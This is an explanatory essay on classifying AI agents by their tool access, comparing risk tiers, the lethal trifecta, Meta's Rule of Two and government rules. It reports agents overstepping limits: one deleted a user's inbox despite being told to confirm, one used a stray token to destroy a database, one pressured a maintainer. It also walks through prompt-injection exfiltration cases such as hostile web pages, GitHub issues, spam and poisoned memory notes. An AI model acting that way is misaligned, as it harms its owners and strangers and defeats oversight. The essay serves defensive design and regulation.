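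Authority, A(T, E), is defined to include the effects of any sequence of calls, so it is the same whether the model makes the calls one at a time or writes a program that makes them. But a program can make mistakes faster, and a faulty loop could delete a thousand events before anyone noticed, so a limit on the number of calls would be sensible.

The method recovers some of the shell's efficiency but little of its ability. It used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than ordinary typed tools, but clearly outscored them in only one of the four comparisons, for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany. Bash beat it by an average of 21.2 points on that benchmark and 7.7 on the other. Only 65% of its calls on TheAgentCompany succeeded, compared with more than 90% for the other interfaces. Mak and colleagues suggest that models may find it hard to handle errors from inside a program.

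The solution is also partial because it works only if the restricted Python environment has no gaps and the catalogue has no general-purpose tools. Adding "run_pipeline" or a function that can email anyone would bring the problem back.

Mak and colleagues recommend bash where an operator can isolate the code, and programmatic tool calling where security rules require a fixed catalogue. That is reasonable, but isolation offers limited protection for tasks like those in TheAgentCompany, because the agent needs the company's chat and files to do its job. A sandbox could protect everyone else's systems while leaving the company's own exposed.

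### Egress limits and credential brokers

An operator who wants to keep the shell can limit its network connections. OpenAI warns in its security guide that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls. For example, the agent could avoid an email tool's approval step by writing a program that contacts the mail server directly. If the operator blocks that connection, the agent can send mail only through the email tool, where the approval step applies.

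Egress limits control which sites an agent can reach, but not what it does there. If the list of allowed addresses includes GitHub because the agent needs to download code, the agent may also be able to post public comments there. To prevent that, the operator needs a gateway that checks what each request does as well as its destination.

The other option is to keep credentials where the agent can't read them. The agent's program sends a request without a key to a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox. If the broker allows the request, it adds the key and passes the request on. OpenAI recommends this kind of separation, along with credentials that expire quickly and work for only one task and one service.

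A broker would have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. With a broker, the agent never sees the key, so it can't copy it, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can't steal it for later use. In an emergency, a broker can refuse to issue new credentials, but earlier ones keep working until they expire or someone revokes them, even if the agent has been stopped.

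But hiding a key doesn't remove the authority that comes with it. If the broker will send any email the agent asks for, the agent can send any email. Like Tymshare's compiler, the broker is then using its own permission to carry out someone else's wishes. An auditor who searched the sandbox for keys would find none and might wrongly place the system in tier 2.

Hardy's remedy was to replace names with capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a particular thing and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, instead of a file name that the compiler opens using its own general permission. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have passed one on. A broker could likewise give the agent a function that can only reply to Bob's last email. Miller and Shapiro describe a version in which a stand-in forwards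 requests to the real service, and the owner can switch off the stand-in at any time.

Such a function is a typed tool. An operator can therefore combine the approaches by giving the agent typed tools for the few actions that affect other people, and a shell with no outside connections to do calculations and work with files. This looks like the best compromise for many companies, but Mak and colleagues didn't test it. Their agents with both bash and typed tools could still reach the company's services through the shell, so the results don't show how much of the shell's advantage would remain without that access.

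### When the tiers collapse

A code interpreter collapses the tiers for any higher-tier service that its code can reach and cause to act, whether or not the list of tools mentions that service. The code may have a valid credential, find or register one while it runs, or get another program to use that program's own credential.

The tiers do not collapse if the code has no connections, or if it can act only through a fixed set of narrow tools. An interpreter with a few permitted connections can also stay in tier 2 if the operator knows what each connected service will do for it and none of those services will contact outsiders, spend money or run code elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

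Two systems whose only listed tool is "run_python" can therefore be three tiers apart. When the developer can't show what the code can reach, the cautious course is to use Miller's upper limit, which means assuming the agent will use every connection and credential within reach and placing the system in the highest tier that this allows.

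## Rules about combinations of tools

Classifying a system by the highest tier it can reach leaves out everything else it can do. If a developer can grant or withhold each of the five kinds of access separately, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible toolsets. A strict ladder, in which every system also has all the tiers below its own, describes only six of them: no tools, tier 1 alone, tiers 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. An agent that can search the web and send email but can't run code, for example, isn't on the ladder.

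Classifying by highest tier gives all 32 toolsets a label, but the labels are coarse, because half of the toolsets include payments and are therefore in tier 5. The count of 32 is also a simplification, because the grants overlap. For example, a logged-in browser can also send messages.

### Two harmless tools

Suppose one tool reads the documents in a folder on someone's computer and another fetches web pages. The file reader can't send data out, and the page fetcher can send text to outsiders in the addresses it requests but can't read the files. If the user installs both, a hostile page can include instructions for the agent to open last year's tax return and request an address that contains the owner's income. Deep research leaked emails in much this way. Both tools only read, so ranking the agent by its highest-tier tool would put it in tier 1, the same as with either tool alone.

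Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses three capabilities to prove that combining safe capabilities can be unsafe. Two are harmless separately, but a system with both gains the third, which is forbidden. The mathematics is elementary, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such effects for decades. More usefully, the paper shows that any system can be classified using a complete list of the smallest unsafe sets of capabilities. This works because every subset of a safe set is also safe, so a system is unsafe exactly when it contains one of the listed sets.

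A tier limit is a list of forbidden sets of tools in which each set contains only one tool. A rule against tiers 4 and 5, for example, forbids messages and payments individually. A tier limit cannot forbid combining the file reader with the page fetcher without forbidding at least one of them outright.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often such pairs occur among skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They scanned 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry for ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and making outbound connections. The 651 skills that contained none of these combinations form 211,575 pairs. The scanner flagged 22% of the pairs, but it matched words and code patterns and raised many false alarms. A human reviewer, helped by two models, checked 200 of the flagged combinations,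 and the results suggest that about 18% of all the flags are real risks. Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4% of the pairs, or about 8,600, are dangerous but would pass a check of single skills. This estimate assumes that several flags on one pair tend to be right or wrong together.

An agent's combination of tools determines what it can do, but whether it uses a dangerous pair depends largely on the model. When a user asked outright for a script to be downloaded and run, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine controlled trials, Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Opus 4.7 usually issued only the download command. Six models from other developers agreed to the same request more often with no skills installed than with the dangerous pair.

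### The lethal trifecta

The best-known combination rule comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that can access private data, read content the attacker controls, and send data to outsiders. Removing any one of these three abilities stops the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

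A single product can have all three. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read private repositories, open pull requests, and read public issues, which anyone can file. An attacker could file an issue with instructions to put private code in a pull request, then read the code there. Companies have promptly fixed most flaws of this kind in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison worries more about users who combine tools from different suppliers, since no supplier can protect the whole set.

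In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools and confirmed by running them that 1,062 had at least one of the three properties. Of those, 1,043 had exactly one and only two had all three. An inspector who checked each tool separately for all three properties would therefore pass nearly all of them.

The researchers then built ten chains of tools, each combining all three properties, and let an agent with no approval checks read hostile text. Nine chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Results again varied by model in a further test of one chain, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash often succeeded.

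One of the two tools with all three properties runs any command it receives, so a combination rule, like a tier, has to account for a toolset's authority.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. If a hostile email makes an agent delete a database, no data leaves, but the owner has still lost it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third part to include such damage. It names three properties:

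- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these three within a session, which lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta adapted the idea from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline that allows browser code to combine any two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three.

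Three properties give eight combinations, and only the last requires supervision:

| Properties | Example | Supervision required? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A chatbot without tools that answers its owner's general questions | No |
| A | A summariser of stored public web pages | No |
| B | A search tool for records that only trusted staff can write | No |
| C | An agent that edits files in an empty test system | No |
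| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details, but can't book anything by itself | No |
| A and C | A research agent that fills in web forms from a browser with no saved logins | No |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes live systems but reads only material from trusted authors | No |
| A, B and C | An email assistant that reads all incoming mail and can write to anyone | Yes |

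The examples with two properties are Meta's. The rule is easy to remember, and its main strength is that it doesn't depend on detecting hostile text. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls it the best practical advice available and cites research by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues as support. They kept adjusting their attacks on 12 published defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. Several models released since then resist nearly all the attacks in their developers' tests, so the case for relying on the rule alone is now weaker. But a developer who removes a property doesn't have to predict how the model will respond to a new attack.

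### Three versions of Email-Bot

Meta gives the example of an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that summarises new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attack can succeed because the bot has all three properties, and the developer can prevent it by removing any one of them.

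Without A, the bot reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. The bot can still reply by itself, but it can't help with a message from a new client or a delivery company. The filter would also have to cover old mail in the inbox, and it would fail if a friend forwarded the attacker's email or lost control of their account.

Without B, the bot has no sensitive data or systems to expose. Meta's example is a bot in a test environment, which is safe but useless for managing a real inbox. A more practical version might answer questions sent to a shop's public address using only the current message and a published price list, but it couldn't check a customer's past orders.

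Without C, the bot can read everything but can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The user keeps summaries and drafting but loses unattended replies to strangers. For most people, this is probably the smallest sacrifice. The developer would also have to stop the bot from deleting mail or opening web addresses it constructs itself, because both count as C.

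The approval version shows that the categories are less clear-cut than they look. Meta classes it as having only A and B, but one could equally describe it as an agent with all three properties and a supervisor. Either way, its safety depends on someone reading the draft.

### NIST's grid

The table of permissions and environments from NIST has six cells. Each cell below gives NIST's example and then the tiers that seem to fit there:

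| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval from a document collection. Tier 1 with a fixed document store. | Use of one application's interface. Tier 2 with the user's own files, tier 3 in one project folder, tier 4 with messages to named colleagues, tier 5 with a capped card at one approved shop. | A coding agent in a trusted repository. Tier 3 with full access. |
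| Untrusted | Deep research. Tier 1 on the open web. | Browser use. Tier 2 with a stranger's file, tier 3 in a browser, tier 4 with fixed replies to strangers, tier 5 with a capped card at any shop. | Computer use. Tier 3 with full access and the open web, tier 4 with any message to anyone, tier 5 with unlimited transfers. |

Each of the middle cells contains four of the five tiers, and tier 3 alone is spread over four cells, so a system's tier is a poor guide to its place in the grid. Some placements are debatable. For example, a tool that can email anyone could be called constrained because it has only two inputs, but its effects have no fixed limit.

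The grid distinguishes an agent that can edit one folder from an agent that can change anything on the machine, while the Rule of Two would treat them alike. But the grid doesn't account for private data. Participants in NIST's workshop suggested combining several classifications, and adding private data to the grid as a third dimension would be an obvious start.

### Errors without an attacker

All these rules except NIST's grid mainly address outsiders who manipulate an agent, but a model can also cause harm by mistake. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email anyway. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was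 working on. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives Yue's explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, in which a shorter summary replaces earlier parts of the context.

The Rule of Two would have required supervision here, because the agent had all three properties. Yue had asked for supervision, but only in the prompt. A version that read mail only from her friends would have satisfied the rule without supervision, and it could still have deleted the inbox.

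Meta's coding example has the same gap. It allows an agent that reads only trusted material to change live systems without approval, but PocketOS lost its database to an agent that no attacker had misled. Meta says the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges or spam. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

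A stricter combination rule could cover a model that misbehaves on its own. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that removes forbidden combinations of permissions before an agent starts work. In one example, an agent that checks a company's AI training software for a known flaw has access to both the internet and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a deceptive agent could send the weights out. The proposed rule restricts internet access for any agent that can access the weights.

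The Rule of Two can apply even without hostile input. If a developer doesn't trust the model, property A is in effect always present, so the rule allows only one of the other two properties. This strict reading would rule out the unattended coding agent and much other useful work, so it makes sense mainly where a single failure would be very harmful.

### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only write to or communicate with systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

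The reply answers part of the objection, but it protects only the user. The agent that pressured an open-source maintainer during AISI's tests needed no private data to do so. An agent with only A and C could also flood a forum with spam or attack a stranger's server. If B covered every system that matters to anyone, almost every agent on the open internet would have it.

Willison (2025) describes Tim Kellogg's alternative, which labels tools red or blue. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical action, one that nobody would want an attacker to trigger. An agent should never mix red and blue tools. This rule excludes the pair that Willison objected to, and it makes developers judge each action by its consequences. But it is so strict that an agent that reads strangers' mail could never send an important message. People would also have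 to agree on which actions are critical.

### Properties that change during a session

An agent may gain or lose properties as it works. Meta allows an agent to start with A and C, searching the internet, and then gain access to internal systems once its ability to communicate is turned off. This switch must be one-way because hostile text from the web stays in the context. If the agent could communicate again after reading internal files, instructions in that text could make it send the company's secrets to the attacker. A harness therefore has to track what the agent has already read as well as which tools are switched on.

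Many agents save notes for later, so starting a new session may not clear the context as intended. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, warns that a poisoned note can affect every session that loads it. An agent could read a hostile page on Monday, save a false "preference" to copy invoices to an outside address, and act on it on Friday while reading only trusted mail. Friday's session would appear to have only B and C. The rule holds only if notes from a session with property A count as untrusted input in later sessions.

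### Agents that need all three

McKerchar argues that people want agents that read private data, understand outside information and take action, and that some companies' trials have failed because the agents were too restricted to be useful. If most agents need all three properties, the rule mostly amounts to requiring supervision. Meta accepts that people may blindly confirm a warning and that human approval is poorly suited to background work. It is researching whether other models could supervise agents.

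This objection is strong if the rule is meant as a complete solution, but many tasks can be divided between agents. One agent could read strangers' emails and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as an order number and a delivery date. Another could update the order from the form without seeing the emails. An attacker could still enter a false date, but the form would leave much less room for instructions. A developer who has to justify all three properties in one session also has a reason to look for such a division.

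### What tiers catch and combinations miss

The two kinds of rule can give opposite answers about the same system:

| System | Highest tier | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a mailbox and opens live web pages | 1 | A, B and C: supervision required |
| Runs code in an offline sandbox on the user's payroll and a stranger's spreadsheet | 2 | A and B: allowed |
| Changes a live database, reading only material from trusted staff | 3 | B and C: allowed |
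| Can transfer all its owner's savings, reading only the owner's messages | 5 | B and C: allowed |

Only the combination rule catches the possible leak in the first row. The tiers do better in the last row. No stranger can instruct that agent, so the Rule of Two would let it work alone, even though a misread message could cost the owner everything. The rule treats properties B and C as either present or absent, so it doesn't distinguish a $50 card from a life's savings.

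Spera's lists of unsafe sets can include both single capabilities and combinations. Unlimited transfers would be listed on their own, regardless of who gives the instructions. Private data, untrusted content and a live connection would be listed only as a set of three, so a developer could still offer any two of them.

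## Writing tool access into an enforceable definition

Governments have begun to mention tools in their rules and guidance on agents. In the main texts from the European Union, Singapore, the United States and China, tools are one factor among several, and none of these texts ranks tools in tiers.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already apply to agents.

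The Commission can consider a model's tools when deciding whether it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies that provide such models have extra duties. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models individually using the criteria in Annex XIII. *Recital 111* of the Act, which explains this power, gives examples of the criteria, including the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The recital calls for an overall assessment, so access to a payment tool would not by itself put a model in the category. But the Commission says tool use or autonomy can be decisive.

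Tool access is an awkward criterion to apply because a model has no tools until somebody connects them. The same model might run in a chatbot that looks up train times and in an agent with a company's bank login. The model's provider can take responsibility for the tools it supplies, but it can't list every tool its customers will connect.

Once a model is classified as posing a systemic risk, its provider must also consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how to do this. These duties follow from the model's classification, regardless of which tools a customer gives it.

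The Act classifies systems as "high-risk" mainly by their use. A program that ranks job applicants could be high-risk even if it has no tools, while an assistant that buys groceries with its owner's card might not be.

### Singapore and the United States

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), goes into more detail about tools. It separates an agent's action space from its autonomy. Tools and their permissions determine the action space, while instructions and human involvement determine autonomy.

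IMDA lists factors that affect how much damage a failure could do and, separately, factors that affect how likely a failure is. Several depend on the agent's tools, such as whether it can write or only read and whether anyone can undo its actions, while others, such as the task's complexity and the field's tolerance for error, do not. Access to external systems is on both lists because a connection can expose the agent to hostile text and leak private data.

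In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation software, used similar factors to sort its own staff's IT requests into tiers for an agent to handle. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles the lowest tier without an engineer. This tier includes password resets and makes up 60% of requests. In the middle tier, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The top tier includes changes to live systems and security settings.

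These tiers rank tasks, so the same agent can work in more than one tier. They also depend on someone judging each task's consequences correctly. Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible, but an impostor who obtained one could copy an employee's email before anyone noticed.

In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the Center has asked for public comments on agent security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents create new threats and that established security principles need adapting. Respondents suggested that the government offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. Neither the summary nor NIST's tables of tools create a legal category, and NIST invites developers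 to adapt the tables to their own needs.

### China's rules on agents

In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions, a policy document on agents. According to China's State Council, the document defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The definition doesn't mention tools, although an agent would need some to execute anything.

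The document calls for tiers based on where people use an agent and what impact it could have, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require registration, testing and recalls. For lower-risk fields, including office work, the document relies mainly on self-assessment and industry rules. It mentions "extension tools" only in connection with supply-chain security.

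Sorting agents by sector could put an assistant that reads a company's mail and writes to anyone under the lighter rules, because it does office work. The document partly addresses this by separating decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. It doesn't assign actions to these groups, so it leaves open whether an agent may send an email by itself. A ranking of tools could help regulators decide which actions belong in each group.

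China also has a national standard for connecting agents, with a unified identity system, which Cao (2026) describes in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei and Alibaba launched a voluntary pact. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists its eight measures, which include trust systems and user protection but no classification of tools.

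### Tools added after approval

Suppose a regulator approves a customer-support agent that can search tickets, and the company later adds a refund tool. If the approval applies to the product by name, it now covers refunds that nobody assessed. If it applies to an exact list of tools, the company needs a new approval even to add a calculator. No regulator could review every such addition for assistants that connect to thousands of apps.

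EU law takes a middle course for high-risk systems. According to the Commission, a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Adding the refund tool would probably count as substantial and adding the calculator would not, but companies and regulators could argue about many tools in between.

A regulator could reduce such arguments by approving limits on the agent instead of a list of its tools. The approval would state which accounts the agent may use, which addresses it may contact and how much it may spend. The company could then add a calculator and just record the change, but it would need a new approval for the refund tool because the agent previously couldn't pay anyone.

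OpenAI recommends a fresh review when an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. A list of tools may not show any of the last three.

### Connectors that gain write actions

A system's tools can also change without its operator adding any. Suppose the supplier of a read-only calendar connector releases an update that lets it delete events. If the harness loads the new tool description automatically, the model can then delete events.

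OpenAI advises companies to treat such a change as relevant to security and to block new actions until the person responsible has reviewed them. A harness could do this by keeping a copy of each approved description and refusing any tool whose description no longer matches. But this check would not detect a supplier changing the code behind a tool without changing its description.

A read-only credential protects against both changes. If the calendar service has issued a token that only permits reading, it will reject any request from the connector to delete an event. The list of 15 permissions in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* follows this principle by matching each permission to a type of credential that a company could issue. The list separates reading from writing where the security risks differ. It leaves out a general "internal search" permission because no single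 credential could grant it.

A law could likewise define read-only access by what the credential permits instead of how the tool is described. This would work only where services offer narrow credentials and developers choose them. The token that PocketOS's agent found had the broadest access its hosting company offered.

### Tools that agents write

A coding agent might write a small program to rename files, save it, and use it again the next day. The agents that Mak and colleagues tested similarly wrote their own chat programs. If every such program counted as a new tool, the agent might need approval several times an hour, but if none did, it could create a tool that no regulator had assessed.

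A better test is whether a saved program gives the agent any authority it didn't already have. A program that runs in the same sandbox, with the same connections and credentials, gives it none, because the agent could have carried out the same steps without saving them. A regulator can ignore such a program and concentrate on the sandbox.

An agent's program should count as a new tool if it runs somewhere with wider access than the agent has. For example, a colleague might install the agent's invoice program on a server that holds a payment key. If the agent can then start the program, the agent has gained a way to spend money. The same test applies when an agent starts a second agent, which needs its own assessment if its permissions are wider than the first agent's.

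### When reviewers disagree

Stein's raters often disagreed about which tools were general-purpose, so a law that relied on the term would invite disputes. Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping*, a model labelled the permissions that office tasks required, and human review covered 688 separate decisions across 60 of those tasks. Before any disagreements were resolved, agreement was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a measure closely related to the agreement score in Stein's study. The tasks came from a fictional company with a written policy, and the labelling had its own rules, so agreement would probably be lower at a real company.

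Broader judgments are less consistent. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated how ready various methods of governing AI are for use. A second rater gave the same rating for five of seven methods, and kappa was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. The sample is tiny, and these figures measure something different from Stein's.

A law could replace the term "general-purpose" with two questions:

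- Can the model supply code or commands that the tool will run?
- Can the model write text and also choose who receives it?

A shell meets the first test, and an email tool that can write to anyone meets the second. A page reader that opens any address the model composes also meets the second, because the model can send text in the address. A search tool that sends queries only to one search engine meets neither. A company couldn't avoid the rule by calling its browser a "form assistant". Inspectors would still have to look beyond a tool's inputs, because a tool called "run_pipeline" might take only a name but run scripts that the agent can edit.

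### Where to draw the line around code

A policy that allows reasoning but restricts independent action faces a dilemma over code execution. Models that can't run code can still search and answer, but they can't calculate exactly or check their proofs. Yet code execution is a general-purpose tool, so allowing it may let models do almost anything the policy was supposed to prevent.

Four systems show what is at stake:

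- A proof-checking system writes mathematical proofs in Lean and runs the checker in an offline container until it accepts one.
- A deep research assistant reads public web pages for half an hour and writes a report.
- A coding agent works on a copy of a private repository, tests its changes without an outside connection, and leaves them for a person to accept.
- A personal assistant reads its owner's mail and can write to anyone without approval.

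The policy should presumably allow the first three and restrict the fourth. Here is how they fare under three possible lines:

| What the policy allows | Proof checker | Deep research | Coding agent | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Search, and code in anything called a sandbox | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Search, and code without outside connections or credentials | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

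The first line bars the proof checker, which is probably the least dangerous of the four. A person could still run the checker and paste the errors back, but a hard proof may take hundreds of attempts. A typed tool called "check_proof" could instead accept a proof and return any errors. But Lean is also a programming language, and a file can contain commands that run while Lean is checking it, so the typed tool would in effect be a code interpreter and would need a sandbox anyway.

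The second line gives the right answers in the table only if the sandbox is closed. If the sandbox has open internet access, code running in it could register an email account and write to strangers, so a company could rebuild much of the mail assistant without listing a mail tool.

The third line closes that gap by limiting outbound network access and keeping credentials out. It preserves exact calculation and proof checking but restricts some other work. The coding agent's operator has to install software packages in advance, and an analyst can't let the model's code fetch today's exchange rates. If a government could draw only one line, this would be a reasonable choice.

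Even so, all three lines would allow the research assistant if its owner connected a mailbox, because its tools would still only read. Radware's attack on Deep Research required only tools that read. All three lines would also still bar the mail assistant, even if its owner had to approve every message. Moving the line up or down the ranking solves neither problem, because the ranking has no levels for private data or approval.

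### Classifying by reachable effects

The main alternative is to classify a system by the effects it can bring about. OpenAI's security guide provides three terms for this:

- The reachable surface covers which data and systems an agent can get at, what it can do there, and where it can send things.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the security controls in force.
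- The maximum completed effect is the worst result an agent can bring about before someone or something independent has to decide.

The coding agent above resembles OpenAI's example of an agent that fixes a bug in a private repository. That agent may run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but it can't merge the change.

The agent's reachable surface includes all the code in the repository and any passwords left there by mistake. Its effective blast radius is smaller because repository rules block unapproved packages and changes to security tests, and egress controls help keep the code inside the company. The agent can still waste time or propose a harmful change.

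The maximum completed effect appears to be a bad draft that waits for a reviewer. But some companies run automatic tests on every new draft. If those tests have access to live systems, the agent's code could do damage there before anyone reads it. Small changes to the setup make a large difference:

| Setup | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|
| Draft only, with isolated tests and no open egress | A harmful draft waits for review |
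| Open egress added | A stranger receives the company's private code |
| Automatic tests with live credentials added | The agent's code alters customers' data |
| Permission to merge added, where merging releases the software | Customers run faulty or malicious code |

The list of tools could be identical in the first three rows.

A law based on effects would still need a threshold. For example, it could restrict any system that can disclose private data, change something outside its own workspace, write to outsiders or spend money before somebody else makes a decision. The proof checker and the coding agent in the first row would be exempt. The research assistant would be exempt until its owner connected a mailbox, and the mail assistant would be exempt from the restriction on writing to outsiders if a person approved each message.

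The word "independent" is the weak point, because a company could place a second model, or a user who approves everything, in front of each action and claim that the maximum completed effect was now small. OpenAI's guide warns against relying only on advisory checks, such as a model's review, to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. IMDA suggests monitoring how often human reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, which could help identify a reviewer who approves 400 actions in an hour, probably without considering each one.

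The guide also gives no scale for comparing effects, so regulators would have to decide whether leaking one home address is worse than losing $500. OpenAI wrote it for corporate security teams, which can settle such questions by company policy, but a court would need a clearer standard.

### What an inspector could verify

The tool list's great advantage is that it is cheap to check. An inspector can read it in minutes, and a second inspector will find the same tools. Classifying by effects requires more evidence:

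| Question | Does the tool list answer it? | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions can the model call? | Yes | Nothing, if the list is current |
| Where can its code connect? | No | Network rules, and attempts to reach forbidden addresses |
| What can its credentials do? | No | The permissions recorded by the service that issued them |
| What will connected services do for it? | No | Documentation and tests, which may miss something |
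| Who decides before an effect occurs? | No | Approval settings and records of refusals |

Much of this is ordinary security work. IMDA recommends testing an agent's restrictions by trying actions the restrictions should block. An inspector could run a program in the sandbox that tries to contact an outside server, or try to delete a test file with a read-only token. If the attempt succeeds, the developer's description is wrong, but a failed attempt rules out only that route. OpenAI's agents found routes that OpenAI had missed.

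A company might also show an inspector one configuration and run another the next day. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that 15 have a technical basis in products already on the market. But their readiness depends on a cooperative operator, and none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. Tool lists also depend on a cooperative company, since it can leave a tool off the list it hands over. Records of past actions make both kinds of deception harder. OpenAI recommends logging each tool action with its destination, approvals and result, and an inspector could compare those logs with what the company declared.

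Regulators could use the two methods in turn. The list and a statement of what private data the system can read would be enough to exempt a chatbot that searches only public pages through one search engine. If a system had a shell, an open mailbox or another tool that met either test above, the regulator would assume the worst about its effects until the developer showed that limits on them were enforced.

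This puts the cost of proof on the developer, which could be hard on small companies. A cloud provider could reduce that cost by having a closed sandbox inspected once and renting it to thousands of companies. Each would then have to show only that it hadn't added connections, credentials or outside tools.
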